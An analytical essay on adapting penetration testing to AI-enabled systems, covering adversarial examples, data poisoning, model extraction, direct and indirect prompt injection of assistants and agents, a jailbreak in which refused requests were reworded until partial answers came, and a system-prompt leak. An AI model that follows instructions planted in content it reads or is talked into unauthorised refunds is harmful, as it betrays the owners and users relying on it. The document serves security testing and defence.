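# Penetration testing of machine-learning systems: what carries over from conventional practice and what has to change

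## What a penetration test does and what a learned component changes

A penetration test is an authorised simulated attack on a computer system, carried out to find out whether an adversary could exploit its weaknesses and what the consequences would be. The testers use real attackers' tools and techniques within limits that the system's owner has agreed to in writing, then report how far they got and what to repair. Companies have long bought these tests for networks and web applications, and now also want them for systems in which machine learning determines part of the behaviour. Much of the method carries over, but some of it relies on assumptions that fit ordinary software better.

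### Planning, discovery, attack, reporting

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a standard account of the procedure, the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, in September 2008. Its lists of tools have dated more than its method. NIST divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, and adds that other divisions would also work.

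During planning, before anyone touches the target, the testers and the owner set goals, get management's written approval, and write the rules of engagement. These rules state what the testers may do, to which systems and when, and at what point they must stop. An organisation's policies normally forbid breaking into its systems, and the rules of engagement exempt the testers from that ban.

Discovery starts with collecting facts about the target, such as network addresses, open ports, employees' names, and the version numbers that services send when a client connects. Some testers also search the rubbish for passwords on scraps of paper. Testers then compare these facts with public databases of known vulnerabilities and with their own experience. Doing this by hand is slow, but it can find new or obscure weaknesses that automated tools miss.

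In the attack phase, the testers try to exploit the candidates, moving to the next when one fails. A successful exploit confirms the weakness but often gains them only a little, such as an ordinary user's account or a view of part of the network that was invisible from outside. NIST therefore draws an arrow from attack back to discovery. The testers survey again from their new foothold and attack what they could not see before. An attack path is the ordered series of steps that takes an adversary from initial access to a harmful result, and most tests are a search for one. NIST describes testers as looking for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any single vulnerability would.

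Reporting continues throughout the test. It begins with the plan, the testers keep logs as they work, and the final report lists the findings. A finding is one reported weakness, with its evidence, impact, severity and recommended remedy.

Penetration testing is expensive, and it is somewhat risky because real attacks on live systems sometimes break them. NIST says one test a year may be enough, with cheaper scanning in between.

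People in the trade still confuse vulnerability scans with penetration tests. A vulnerability scanner identifies the software a machine is running and compares it, or its responses, with signatures of known vulnerabilities. The scanner reports possible weaknesses, which a penetration tester tries to exploit to confirm that they exist. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), a supplement for businesses that handle payment cards, says that a scan takes seconds or minutes per machine, while a test takes days or weeks.

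The extra effort lets testers judge the consequences of a weakness. NIST gives the example of a file server that a scanner rates as a moderate risk because it transmits passwords unencrypted. If the server only offers public files to anonymous visitors, there are no passwords to expose and the rating is too high. Underrating a risk is more worrying. A scanner may find several weaknesses and rate each of them low, but it cannot detect that an attacker could combine them to break in, so the owner is left falsely confident.

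### One SQL injection from discovery to retest

SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. In an SQL injection, text that should have been data becomes part of the command. MITRE's *CWE-89*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, includes a small faulty program that shows how this happens. A tester might find that program in a customer's web application.

The program lets each user search a list of their own items. It takes the user's name from the login and the item's name from a search box, and inserts both into a command that requests the items with that owner and name. Quotation marks in the command mark where the item's name begins and ends. The program doesn't stop users from typing a quotation mark of their own, and the database interprets the text they type after it as SQL.

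The tester types an item name with a stray quotation mark and gets a database error instead of an empty list. A scanner could have found this error too, and would have reported a possible injection. To prove it, the tester logs in as an ordinary user and enters text that ends the item's name early and adds a condition that is always true. This defeats the restriction to the user's own items, so the page lists everyone's. The tester saves the request and the response and stops there. On some database servers, an attacker could use the same flaw to append a command that deletes the whole table, and the tester can report that risk without deleting anything.

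The developer finds the code that joins the strings and replaces it with a parameterised query. The program then sends the command and the user's text separately, so the database treats the text as a value whatever characters it contains. This is more reliable than filtering out suspicious characters, even if a filter looks like less work. MITRE considers lists of forbidden characters full of loopholes, and a filter can also block legitimate characters, such as the apostrophe in the surname O'Reilly.

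The last step is a retest, which checks whether remediation worked. NIST says it should be a "mirror copy" of the original test, so the tester logs in with the same kind of account and enters the same text. The page now shows an empty list because no item has that name. IEEE's *Penetration Testing* adds a check that the repair has not introduced a new weakness. If it has not, the owner can close the finding.

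Three working assumptions make the case go so smoothly.

- The fault has a location. A developer can open a file, point at the line and change it.
- The exploit repeats. The same text sent to the same program produces the same result tomorrow, which is why one demonstration counts as proof.
- The fix closes it. After the repair the weakness is gone, for every text a user might type.

The retest alone would not justify the third of these. The tester tried one string and can be confident about the others only by knowing how a parameterised query works. The retest just confirms that the developer put one in the right place. "Closes it" also refers only to the weakness, and a related harm may remain. In another of MITRE's examples, a program looks up a message by a number that the user's browser supplies. Forcing that value to be a whole number prevents the injection, but a user could still request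 somebody else's message by its number unless the program also checks permissions.

MITRE records an extreme case of repetition from 2008, when attackers compromised a large number of web servers with a single injection string that worked against many different programs.

Conventional testers already encounter some weaknesses that do not behave like this. A race condition is a flaw that an attacker can exploit only during a brief interval, for instance while a program is running with raised privileges. A tester may miss the interval many times before hitting it, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that the flaw is absent. But the flaw is in the code, and a programmer can usually remove it permanently.

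All three assumptions fail for social engineering, which covers attempts to trick people into revealing something useful, such as a telephone call from a "help desk" that requests a password. No line of code is at fault, the same call may work on one employee and fail on the next, and training reduces the risk without eliminating it. NIST already accounts for this by advising that the report identify the tactics that failed as well as those that succeeded, so that the organisation can adapt its training. Testers therefore have long experience with weaknesses of this sort in people, but much less with them in software.

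### What changes when behaviour comes from data

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of rules written by a programmer. Developers start with a mathematical function that contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure runs examples through the function and adjusts the parameters until the outputs are close enough to the desired ones. The result is a file of numbers, so a developer can't look up a line that explains why a particular login attempt was classified as harmless.

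An AI-enabled system is a deployed system whose behavior depends materially on one or more learned components. Most of such a system is ordinary software, with databases and passwords, and can still be vulnerable to ordinary attacks such as SQL injection. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks published by NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) argue that the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning opens routes of attack beyond those that ordinary software faces. They also note that the damage from an attack may depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model.

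Harguess and Ward (2025), in *Offensive Security for AI Systems*, draw the contrast too sharply when they say that traditional systems fail deterministically and AI systems non-deterministically. Race conditions can make traditional software fail unpredictably, and a classifier with fixed parameters will, for practical purposes, give the same answer to the same input every time. Irregular behaviour has particular causes that a tester can look for. Language models usually choose each next piece of text partly at random, the material around a request varies, and the vendor may replace the model between two tests. Which assumption fails therefore depends on the attack. A single imaginary system, an assistant that sorts a company's security alerts into those that need a person and those that can wait, is enough to illustrate the main kinds of attack.

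An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that a vision system classified as speed-limit signs. An intruder might similarly reshape malicious traffic to resemble a routine backup so that the alert-sorter misjudges it. A tester may be able to repeat the exploit reliably, but can't trace the error to one faulty parameter, because it comes from many parameters together. Fixing the flaw is also harder to confirm, because training the model to handle this input leaves open what it will do with a slightly different one.

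Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data a component learns from. The trained model then misbehaves, either generally or only when a trigger the attacker chose appears. This fault does have a location in a sense, but it may be in records that an outside supplier collected long ago. Deleting those records does not change a model that has already learned from them.

Two further attacks aim to get information out. In one, model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a working copy. Harguess and Ward suggest that a tester who finds no rate limit should automate the queries and see how good the copy becomes. Each query may be legitimate, so no single request is the exploit, and the leaked information is the output the service exists to provide. A rate limit makes copying the model harder but not impossible, which doesn't fit well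 with the assumption that a fix closes the weakness.

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data, typically from how confidently the model responds to it. Conventional testing can treat one demonstration as proof, but one correct guess about membership is weak evidence because a coin flip would be right half the time. The tester has to guess about many records and show that the guesses beat chance.

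Language models have a weakness similar to SQL injection. A language model generates text by predicting how its input continues, and that input contains both the developer's instructions and the user's text. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions meant to override the developer's. MITRE traces SQL injection to SQL's lack of a real distinction between control and data, and the same description fits a language model. But SQL has a strict grammar, which lets a parameterised query keep commands and values separate. Ordinary prose has no grammar that could do this, and some weaknesses of this kind may have no complete fix. Attacks are also hard to repeat reliably, since a wording that works once may fail on the next attempt even though nothing has changed.

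Many systems also use retrieval, in which software looks up documents relevant to a request and adds them to the model's input. This exposes them to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that a language model later reads and wrongly follows. The attacker needs no account on the system. For the alert-sorter, it might be enough to send an email whose subject line ends up quoted in an alert. The exploit's success depends partly on what else the software retrieved that day, so a tester who repeats the attack exactly may get a different result. The flaw is also harder to locate, because the planted text, the lookup that fetched it and the model that followed it all contributed, and a developer could reasonably start with any of them.

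An agent with tools is a language model that the surrounding software allows to act, for example by searching files, sending messages or closing tickets. The result of each action feeds into the next step. Of the three assumptions, repeatability is weakened most, because a small difference at an early step can lead to a different outcome. Bad output can also lead to a bad action. The tools, however, are ordinary code. If the alert-sorter has no permission to close an alert, no injected instruction can make it close one, and the developer who removed that permission can point to the line of code that changed. All three assumptions can hold for this part of the system, as they did for the database, so a tester should know which part contains the weakness before deciding how much one demonstration proves.

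### Penetration testing, red teaming and evaluation

Buyers of AI security work will come across three terms that overlap in practice. They are easiest to tell apart by each activity's purpose and what the buyer receives.

| Activity | Purpose | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | To show whether an adversary could exploit weaknesses in a particular system, within an agreed scope | Findings, each with evidence and a remedy |
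| AI red teaming | To pursue an adversary's objective by varied means, or, in looser use, to search for any way of making a model misbehave | An account of the attacks that worked and, in a full exercise, of what the defenders missed |
| Model evaluation | To measure what a model can do, or how it tends to behave, on a defined set of tasks | Scores that allow comparison between models or versions |

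The meaning of "red teaming" varies. In conventional security it is close to covert testing, as Radack describes it in *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*. Senior management approves the test but the organisation's IT staff do not know about it, so it also tests how they respond. It shows what damage an adversary could do but is not meant to find every vulnerability. Harguess and Ward use "red team engagement" in much the same sense, for a simulated adversary with a fixed objective who may use any legal means. But they report that "AI red teaming" is a common name for adversarial testing of AI in general.

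A model evaluation doesn't need an adversary. For example, an evaluation could run the alert-sorter on past alerts and count how many it sorts correctly. Some evaluations use a fixed set of attacks and measure how often the model fails. That failure rate describes the model on a test set. It doesn't show whether an outsider could get any of those attacks to the model in the deployed system, or what would happen if one succeeded.

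The boundaries matter because practitioners disagree about whether testing AI is a separate discipline, and the labels don't help much in judging a given piece of work. Harguess and Ward give an example of an AI penetration test in which researchers asked a language model for help with making drugs, laundering money and hacking banks. The model refused some requests, and the researchers reworded them until certain versions drew partial answers. This usefully showed that the content filter could be bypassed under some conditions. But the case as described includes no deployed system that an attacker got into and no owner who would have lost anything. An equivalent test of the alert-sorter would show that somebody can make it write something improper, when its owner wanted to know whether an intruder could get past it.

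## What counts as a successful penetration

The tester in the SQL example knew the attack had worked because the page listed other people's items. Most conventional successes are about as obvious. The tester gets a shell (a prompt for typing commands on somebody else's machine), turns an ordinary account into an administrator's, reads restricted data, or stops a service. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly describes cyber red-teamers as people who usually try to gain unauthorised access to a specific target.

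This is good proof as long as controlling a machine and controlling what it does go together, as they mostly do in ordinary software. An intruder with the administrator's password to a payroll database can change the payroll. But suppose an office door opens by face recognition, and an outsider gets in by wearing patterned glasses that make the classifier match their face to an employee's. The outsider has stolen no password and altered no software, and the log shows an employee arriving for work. Similarly, an email could steer the alert-sorter into filing an intrusion as routine. A tester who looked only for shells and stolen data would report that both systems had withstood the attack.

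### Penetration as a failed objective

Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, propose a criterion that would count both cases. They describe an AI-enabled system in three layers. The bottom layer is its computational resources, such as servers, credentials, code, stored data and the model file. The middle layer is AI-governed behaviour, meaning anything the system does that a learned component materially shapes, such as a classification, a summary or a tool call. The top layer consists of operational objectives, which are outcomes or constraints that the owner expects the system to preserve, stated precisely enough to test. For the office door, the layers are the camera and its server, the decision that a face matches, and the rule that only enrolled people get in.

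The authors define penetration as steering a system's AI-governed behaviour, through feasible steps, so that the system breaks at least one objective. They tie this definition to a threat model, which states who the adversary is, what they can reach and what they want. A tester therefore has to show that this adversary could take the steps, that the steps changed what the system did, and that the change broke a stated objective. For example, altering the model's parameters is feasible for someone who has broken into the place where the owner stores them, but not for a member of the public.

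These conditions exclude most failures of learned components. A classifier that misreads a face in bad light has made an error, but that isn't a penetration. Allahbakhsh and colleagues would not accept "the model was fooled" as a finding, because it omits who fooled the model and what resources that took. They also require objectives that a tester can check, such as a rule against closing serious incidents before an analyst has confirmed them. "The system should be safe" is too vague to test.

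A violation can be indirect. If a person makes the final decision but the system chose and summarised the evidence, an adversary who steers the summary may get the decision they want. The paper counts this as penetration when the system's behaviour materially contributed to the failure. That seems right, although the system's contribution will be hard to establish when the person had other reasons for the decision.

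The paper's definition doesn't cover conventional penetration as a special case, although the paper says it does. If an intruder guesses an administrator's password and copies a customer database without using the model, no learned component has done anything, so on the literal wording there has been no penetration. Model extraction fits the definition poorly for a similar reason, because every answer the attacker collects is one the model was right to give. The obvious fix is to keep two criteria and call a test successful if it meets either. The paper comes close to this in its conclusion, which recommends that testers ask about compromised resources and violated objectives together.

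### Five outcomes, at a door and in a chat window

Allahbakhsh and colleagues sort test results into five outcomes. The table applies these to the office door and to a shop's support chatbot, which uses product pages and customer reviews to answer questions and can issue refunds. Both systems and the counts are imaginary.

The door must not open for anyone who isn't enrolled. Its adversary is an outsider who can wear anything but can't reach the server. The chatbot must not pay a refund unless the shop's records show that the goods were returned. Its adversary is a customer who can type messages and post reviews.

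| Outcome | Face-recognition door | Shop's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | The glasses open the door on 14 of 20 attempts | A false story about a lost parcel gets a refund on 9 of 20 attempts |
| Conditional penetration | The glasses work only after dark, when the lobby is dim | The story works only if the software has also retrieved a review that the customer planted |
| Behavioural susceptibility | The classifier accepts the face, but the door also needs a PIN and stays shut | The chatbot tries to pay, but the payment software checks the records and declines |
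| Non-security model failure | The door refuses an employee who has grown a beard | The chatbot gives an honest customer the wrong deadline for returns |
| No observed penetration | None of the testers' disguises opens the door | None of the testers' messages or reviews produces a refund |

Behavioural susceptibility is probably the most useful category, because conventional reports have no obvious place for it. It means that an adversary can steer the learned component outside its acceptable behaviour, but something else prevents the harm. For example, a pair of glasses might fool the classifier on an office door but fail to open it because the door also requires a PIN. If the office later drops the PIN, the same glasses will open the door, although nobody has changed the classifier. The term is slightly confusing because the paper also uses it for the underlying weakness, and a confirmed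 penetration exploits such a weakness too.

The boundary between confirmed and conditional penetration is somewhat unclear, because every result depends on some conditions, even if only the model version and the camera position. The paper reserves "conditional" for violations that occur only under particular configurations, permissions, retrieved content or surroundings. A manager who read "conditional" as "less serious" would be wrong about the outsider, who can wait until dark, and the customer, who can post the review. The report would be more useful if it also stated whether the adversary can bring the condition about.

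A result of "no observed penetration" covers only the attacks that the testers tried. The label for non-security failures is also provisional. It means that the testers have not established any way for an adversary to cause the error, though a later tester might find one.

### Deciding what counts as failure

The proposal is conceptual. The paper explains how to test a hypothetical security assistant, with a baseline run followed by repeated trials that include the adversary's content, but it reports no trials. So there is no evidence yet that two testers given the same results would pick the same outcome. Giving a dozen testers the same case files and comparing their labels would be an easy way to find out.

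Deciding who writes the objectives is harder. The paper acknowledges that objectives depend on context and are "partly normative", meaning partly a matter of judgement. A client could therefore choose an objective that excludes real failures. If the shop decided only that its chatbot must not pay out more than £500 without approval, nine improper refunds of £40 would no longer count as a penetration. A tester who wanted an impressive report could push for a broader objective, such as never misleading a customer, which almost any long conversation would violate. If the chatbot promises a refund and the payment software then declines it, the shop has lost no money but has misled a customer, so whether this counts as a penetration depends on which objective was written down before the test began.

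One proposed remedy is to fix the objectives before testing, at least for systems where failure would be serious. This stops either side from changing the definition of success after seeing the results, but the definition they agree on may still be a poor one. A CSET piece on the design of AI red-teaming makes a related point with the example of a bank that hires a red team. If the team's tools and methods don't match what the bank needs to protect, the bank may come away with a false sense of security.

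Conventional tests have the same weakness, since a client can always leave its worst server out of scope. But a narrow objective is harder to notice because it looks complete on the page, whereas anyone who compares the scope with the network can see that a server is missing.

The five outcomes offer a better reply. If the objective starts at £500, a tester who talks the chatbot into a £40 refund still reports it as a behavioural susceptibility, and an auditor who reads the report can ask how the £500 threshold was chosen. The outcomes also limit inflated findings somewhat, because a tester with a very broad objective still has to name a realistic adversary and show how that adversary would reach it.

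### The confused deputy

Another fair objection is that security testers knew about harm without a break-in long before they had to test learned components. Web application testers look for business-logic flaws, in which the code runs as written but its rules let a user do something the owner never intended. For example, if an online shop accepts an order for a television with a quantity of −1 and credits the customer with the price, the customer profits without gaining unauthorized access to anything.

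Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, illustrates this with a story he calls "nearly true". About eleven years earlier, he had worked with the computers of Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared machines. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use in a file in its home directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

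Nobody had broken in, and every check had worked as its designers intended. Hardy has trouble saying which code was at fault. The compiler could have refused to write to its home directory, but somebody with proper access might have wanted output there. It could have refused to write to that one file, but the directory held other sensitive files. The code that wrote the output was correct until the operators granted the licence. Hardy concludes that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and had no way to specify which one to use. He calls such a program a confused deputy.

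A language model with tools fits this description well. The shop's chatbot has the shop's authority to pay refunds and takes some of its instructions from strangers. Allahbakhsh and colleagues cite Hardy and draw the same comparison, and they don't claim to have discovered that harm can occur without a break-in. They contribute a rule for deciding when a deputy that learned its behaviour has failed in a way that a penetration test should report, which is a narrower contribution than the paper's subtitle suggests.

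Conventional security also has a remedy for confused deputies, the capability, which is a token that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. With capabilities, the customer would have given the compiler a token for an output file, and could not have directed output to the billing file without a token for it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formally defined what it means for a program to be free of such attacks, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. Semgrep, a company that sells security software, recommends capabilities for AI agents in its post *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) and says that the solution is forty-nine years old.

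Capabilities could prevent the chatbot from touching any order except the one under discussion, whatever a customer typed. They would not help it decide whether the customer should get a refund for that order, because it has permission to pay that refund. The chatbot has to judge whether the request is honest, which Hardy's compiler never had to do.

### A new discipline or an old one

The question of what counts as success reflects a larger dispute about whether attacking AI systems is a branch of security testing or a separate trade. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) call AI red teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming. They mainly argue that attackers use the weakest point they can find, whether or not it is AI, so a team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, isn't imitating them properly. Sinha and colleagues add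 that security testing has already adapted to the internet, cloud computing and connected devices. They would rather extend its rules of engagement, disclosure procedures and tools to AI than build new ones.

Their evidence is a count, taken from an earlier review by largely the same authors, of how many published papers report each stage of an engagement. The review covers 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the AI papers reported pre-engagement work (agreeing goals and rules with the owner), scanning, vulnerability analysis or exploiting ordinary software. All of them reported exploiting an AI component, which none of the cyber papers did.

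These striking numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Papers were presumably put in the AI group because they attack an AI component, so the difference between the groups at that stage is almost guaranteed. The stages are also the ones common in cyber papers, so the comparison judges AI papers against a template their researchers weren't trying to follow. Finally, because the comparison counts publications, it includes academics who attack public models, with no client to agree rules with and no network to scan, but may miss commercial teams that do both and never publish.

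Adversa AI's *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming* (2025), a vendor's summary of the earlier review, reports that 93 of the 99 AI papers studied only direct prompt attacks. If so, the comparison is mostly about jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its own content rules. The figure is second-hand, and the same page also puts the share of jailbreaking at 85%, which doesn't match 93 out of 99 (94%). The comparison supports the complaint that the two groups publish separately, but it can't show that a merged team would find more.

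Julie Peterson of TrojAI, an AI security company, makes the opposing case in an April 2025 article for the Cloud Security Alliance. She quotes the panellist Gavin Klondike, who considers AI red teaming "more holistic than traditional red teaming" because it covers safety, ethics and the system's behaviour as well as security. She adds that generative systems are more dynamic and unpredictable, which makes the threats broader and harder to control. Sinha and colleagues associate the same view with proposals for separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI vulnerabilities and for separate bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Somebody could support either proposal for practical reasons without believing that AI differs in kind from software. Peterson's list of what AI red teaming covers also includes APIs and supporting infrastructure, which are familiar to conventional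 testers.

Sinha and colleagues argue that even if AI systems differ in kind from conventional ones, their vulnerabilities do not. That conclusion is hasty, because they also say that many well-known AI weaknesses have no known fix. They rightly note that conventional security has a few such weaknesses too, including Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the insecure protocol that routes traffic between the internet's networks. But these weaknesses are rare in ordinary software and common in learned components, and even a difference of degree can be large enough to change how testers divide their time.

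In *AI Red Teaming*, a November 2024 post for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Spring and Bawa argue for even more continuity. They treat AI red teaming as a subset of AI testing, and AI testing as a subset of software testing, and say AI evaluators should reuse existing methods rather than reinvent them. Their best example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software contained a race condition that led to several deaths in 1986. The fault was dangerous, hard to reproduce and hard to trace to a single line of code, which people now also say of faults in language models.

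They go too far in calling all software "fundamentally probabilistic". They mention a flaw in the NGINX web server where changing a byte or so of the input could give an attacker total control. That is extreme sensitivity to input rather than chance, because the same bytes can be expected to work again. Still, their point that conventional software testing includes validation, which checks whether a system is fit for its purpose, fits the 2026 definition rather well. A violated operational objective is a failure of fitness for purpose caused by an adversary, so the definition may require less that is new than its authors suppose.

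Not all practitioners are persuaded. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026), by a manager of penetration testers at the security company NVISO, opens with a chatbot that had one rule, never to reveal its internal instructions. The team had tested it against known jailbreak patterns, but two days after launch, a user got it to reveal the instructions with a variation that the automated tests hadn't included. NVISO doesn't identify the team or the product, so this is an anecdote, though a believable one.

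According to NVISO, conventional testing falls short because it assumes that testers can define the right output for each input, that behaviour is deterministic, that the logic is mostly in the source code, and that security boundaries are explicit. A function that calculates discounts should return 10 when given 100, but a request to summarise meeting notes has many acceptable answers. NVISO therefore recommends that testers set bounds on behaviour and check that the system stays within them. It says conventional tests still suit the ordinary software around a model, such as logins and rate limits.

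Much of this applies better to automated test suites than to penetration testing. A penetration tester only has to produce one output that the owner has forbidden, and has never needed to define every correct one. In the anecdote, a user produced a forbidden output, and the failure lay in the fixed list of old attacks. Under the five outcomes, the leak looks like a confirmed penetration if somebody could reproduce it. But the instructions may have contained nothing worth hiding, in which case the leak didn't matter and the team had picked a poor objective.

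Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, think the usual practice is too narrow in whichever field it is done. They trace red teaming to Prussian war games and treat it as an exercise in critical thinking, with broader goals than a penetration test. They argue that today's AI red teams concentrate on flaws in models and neglect how those models interact with users and surroundings. They would examine a system from inception to retirement, starting with whether the problem needs AI at all. They also want AI red teams to learn from cybersecurity's decades of testing and reporting, so they don't fully agree with either side of the dispute.

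A penetration test can't do all of that, and a client who has paid for two weeks of testing won't want to spend them discussing whether to have a chatbot. But Majumdar and colleagues also want the people responsible for a system to say, before anyone builds it, what it must never do. That conversation would produce the operational objectives that the 2026 definition depends on, before anyone had test results to protect.

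On the practical question, the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. *AI security testing*, from OWASP, a group best known for its lists of common web vulnerabilities, advises testers to combine AI red teaming with conventional application testing. It also recommends sending crafted requests to the access controls without going through the model. At the shop, this might reveal that anyone who finds the refund software can call it directly, without having to persuade the chatbot.

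## Scope, permission and threat model

An ordinary contract can give a tester permission to call the shop's refund software directly, because the software has a network address that the shop can put on a list. A conventional scope consists mostly of such lists. It names the hosts, applications, cloud accounts and data stores that the testers may attack, the user accounts they may log in with, and the dates of the test. It also forbids certain actions, such as taking a live service offline, and gives the telephone number of someone who can halt the test at any hour.

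AI-enabled systems still need all of this. But the list of hosts would be the same whether the chatbot could pay refunds of £10 or £10,000, so Allahbakhsh and colleagues want the authorisation to cover behaviour as well as equipment. It should specify whether testers may inject prompts, edit documents that the system retrieves, create fake tickets, poison test data or trigger tool calls.

### What the scope should add

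The table lists the additions, with invented entries for the alert-sorter.

| Item | What the scope records | Entry for the alert-sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Operational objectives | What the system must preserve or prevent | No serious alert closes without an analyst's approval |
| Model | Name, version, host, and settings such as the amount of randomness | A hosted model, fixed at one dated version |
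| Prompt | The version of the developer's standing instructions | Version 12 |
| Retrieval sources | Each collection the software searches, and who can write to it | Past incidents (analysts); threat reports (anyone with a website) |
| Memory | What persists between sessions, and for which users | Notes on each analyst's preferences |
| Tools | Each action, and the permissions of the account that performs it | May edit tickets and look up domains; may not block traffic |
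| Training and feedback data | Which records can reach a later version of the model | Analysts' corrections, collected monthly |

Version numbers matter because the testers will be combining results from two different systems if the provider replaces the model halfway through a two-week test.

The retrieval sources need the most care, because an owner may know every collection that the software searches without knowing who can add to each one. Allahbakhsh and colleagues use the example of a security assistant. They trust the company's own detection rules, commands from logged-in analysts, and approved playbooks (written procedures for handling an incident). They place less trust in logs, email headers, ticket comments and outside threat reports. Sorting the inputs this way takes an afternoon and may expose a weakness before testing begins.

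### Turning "safe" into something testable

Suppose the alert-sorter's owner begins with "the assistant should be safe". When pressed, the owner admits to worrying about an intrusion that nobody notices, so the rule becomes "the assistant should escalate serious incidents". Allahbakhsh and colleagues suggest a sharper rule, that the assistant should not downgrade or close a serious incident before an analyst has confirmed it.

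An adversary could still get around this rule. If the assistant assigns the severity, the adversary can steer it into rating the intrusion as low, and the rule never applies. The rating therefore has to come from something the adversary can't steer, such as fixed detection rules. The analyst might also approve a closure because the assistant's summary left out the evidence, or the assistant could leave the alert open and not tell anyone about it until Monday.

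The paper catches some of these cases with separate failure criteria. For instance, the assistant also fails if its summary omits relevant indicators of compromise, which are traces of an intrusion such as a connection to a hostile address. But a longer version of the objective in the same paper mentions "sufficient evidence" for a closure, and two testers could easily disagree about what is sufficient. A more usable version might be:

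> When the detection rules rate an alert as high, the assistant must show an analyst every indicator on the agreed list within 15 minutes. It must not downgrade or close the alert until the analyst approves.

A tester can check this with a clock and the ticket log. The 15-minute figure is invented, and the owner would have to choose a real one. The wording also doesn't cover medium alerts. For those, the owner might prefer a threshold, such as a minimum share that the assistant must sort correctly while under attack.

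### What an adversary can influence

Conventional threat models describe adversaries mainly by their network position and privileges. An outsider with no foothold or login can still send the company an email that the alert-sorter will read. Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore add influence capabilities, which are the ways an adversary can change what a learned component takes in or learns from.

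| Adversary | What they can alter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public user | Their own prompts and uploaded files | A customer tells the refund chatbot a false story |
| Remote author of content | Web pages, emails, addresses and log entries that the system later reads | An intruder puts instructions in an email's subject line, which an alert then quotes |
| Insider | Internal documents, training labels, feedback and workflow records | An employee edits the page that lists routine alerts |
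| Supplier | Models, datasets, plugins and outside services | A threat-report service describes a hostile domain as harmless |
| Physical attacker | Whatever the sensors pick up, including objects, light and sound | An outsider wears patterned glasses at the office door |

One person can fit several rows. A customer of the shop, for example, is a public user when typing to the chatbot and a remote author when posting a review.

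A threat model should also specify what the adversary can't do. In the paper's example, the attacker has no login, can't read the assistant's standing instructions, and can't change the model or the playbooks, but can plant text in web pages, email headers, log entries and ticket comments. Most of this is realistic, because intruders choose many of the file names and addresses that end up in a company's logs. Ticket comments are more doubtful. If only employees can comment, an outsider would first need a stolen account, and the threat model should include that requirement.

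The testers may have more access than the adversary, which is a sensible use of the client's money. Reading the standing instructions might help them find in an hour an attack that an outsider would take weeks to guess. The final demonstration should use only what the adversary could reach.

### Adversaries who compute gradients

Much of the research on attacking learned components has assumed a better-equipped attacker than most owners will ever face. An attacker who has a model's parameters can calculate the gradient, which measures how a tiny change to each part of an input would change the model's output, and use it to find a change to the input that makes the model fail.

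In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) asked whether anyone outside a laboratory uses gradients to attack models. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples. A security company also gave them data from a phishing detector in daily use. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers found decades-old tricks in a small subset of the rest.

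In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, which suggests that the winners saved queries by spending more time. Research papers tend to leave out this time. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave the cost of an attack or defence in money, and none counted human effort.

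This evidence has gaps. An incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported, and successful evasions are hard to notice. The phishing data includes only samples the detector was unsure about, so it would miss any attack that made the detector confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't yet prove the claim in their paper's title.

The paper's advice, that threat models should cover the whole system and account for the resources an attack requires, is sounder than its title. At Facebook, for example, spam had to get past several layers of filters, the first of which were there to stop high-volume attacks. An attacker who could fool the deep-learning model in the last layer would still have had to get past the earlier layers.

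Later work mostly supports the criticism. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could reach in the systems they worked on, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). Only 4.1% described a system in which outsiders had both the model and a way to submit inputs, both of which a gradient attack on that model requires. A larger share, 34.6%, described one in which outsiders could submit inputs, whether or not they had the model.

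Researchers also tended to assume query limits that were uncommon in practice. Eight of the 11 query-based evasion attacks in the comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a limit that only 4.8% of respondents reported. Most of those who answered allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. In 13 of 16 papers on poisoning, the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data, but only 6.6% of respondents said that their training data was open to the public.

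Even so, Grosse and colleagues found some systems exposed to each of the six kinds of attack they studied. Almost half the respondents (48.1%) further trained someone else's model, which gives a malicious supplier a way to attack even when the company guards its own data well.

The survey is less informative about assistants like the alert-sorter. It excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, and its questions were about direct access. An alert-sorter that no outsider can query would appear closed under those questions, even though any outsider can email it.

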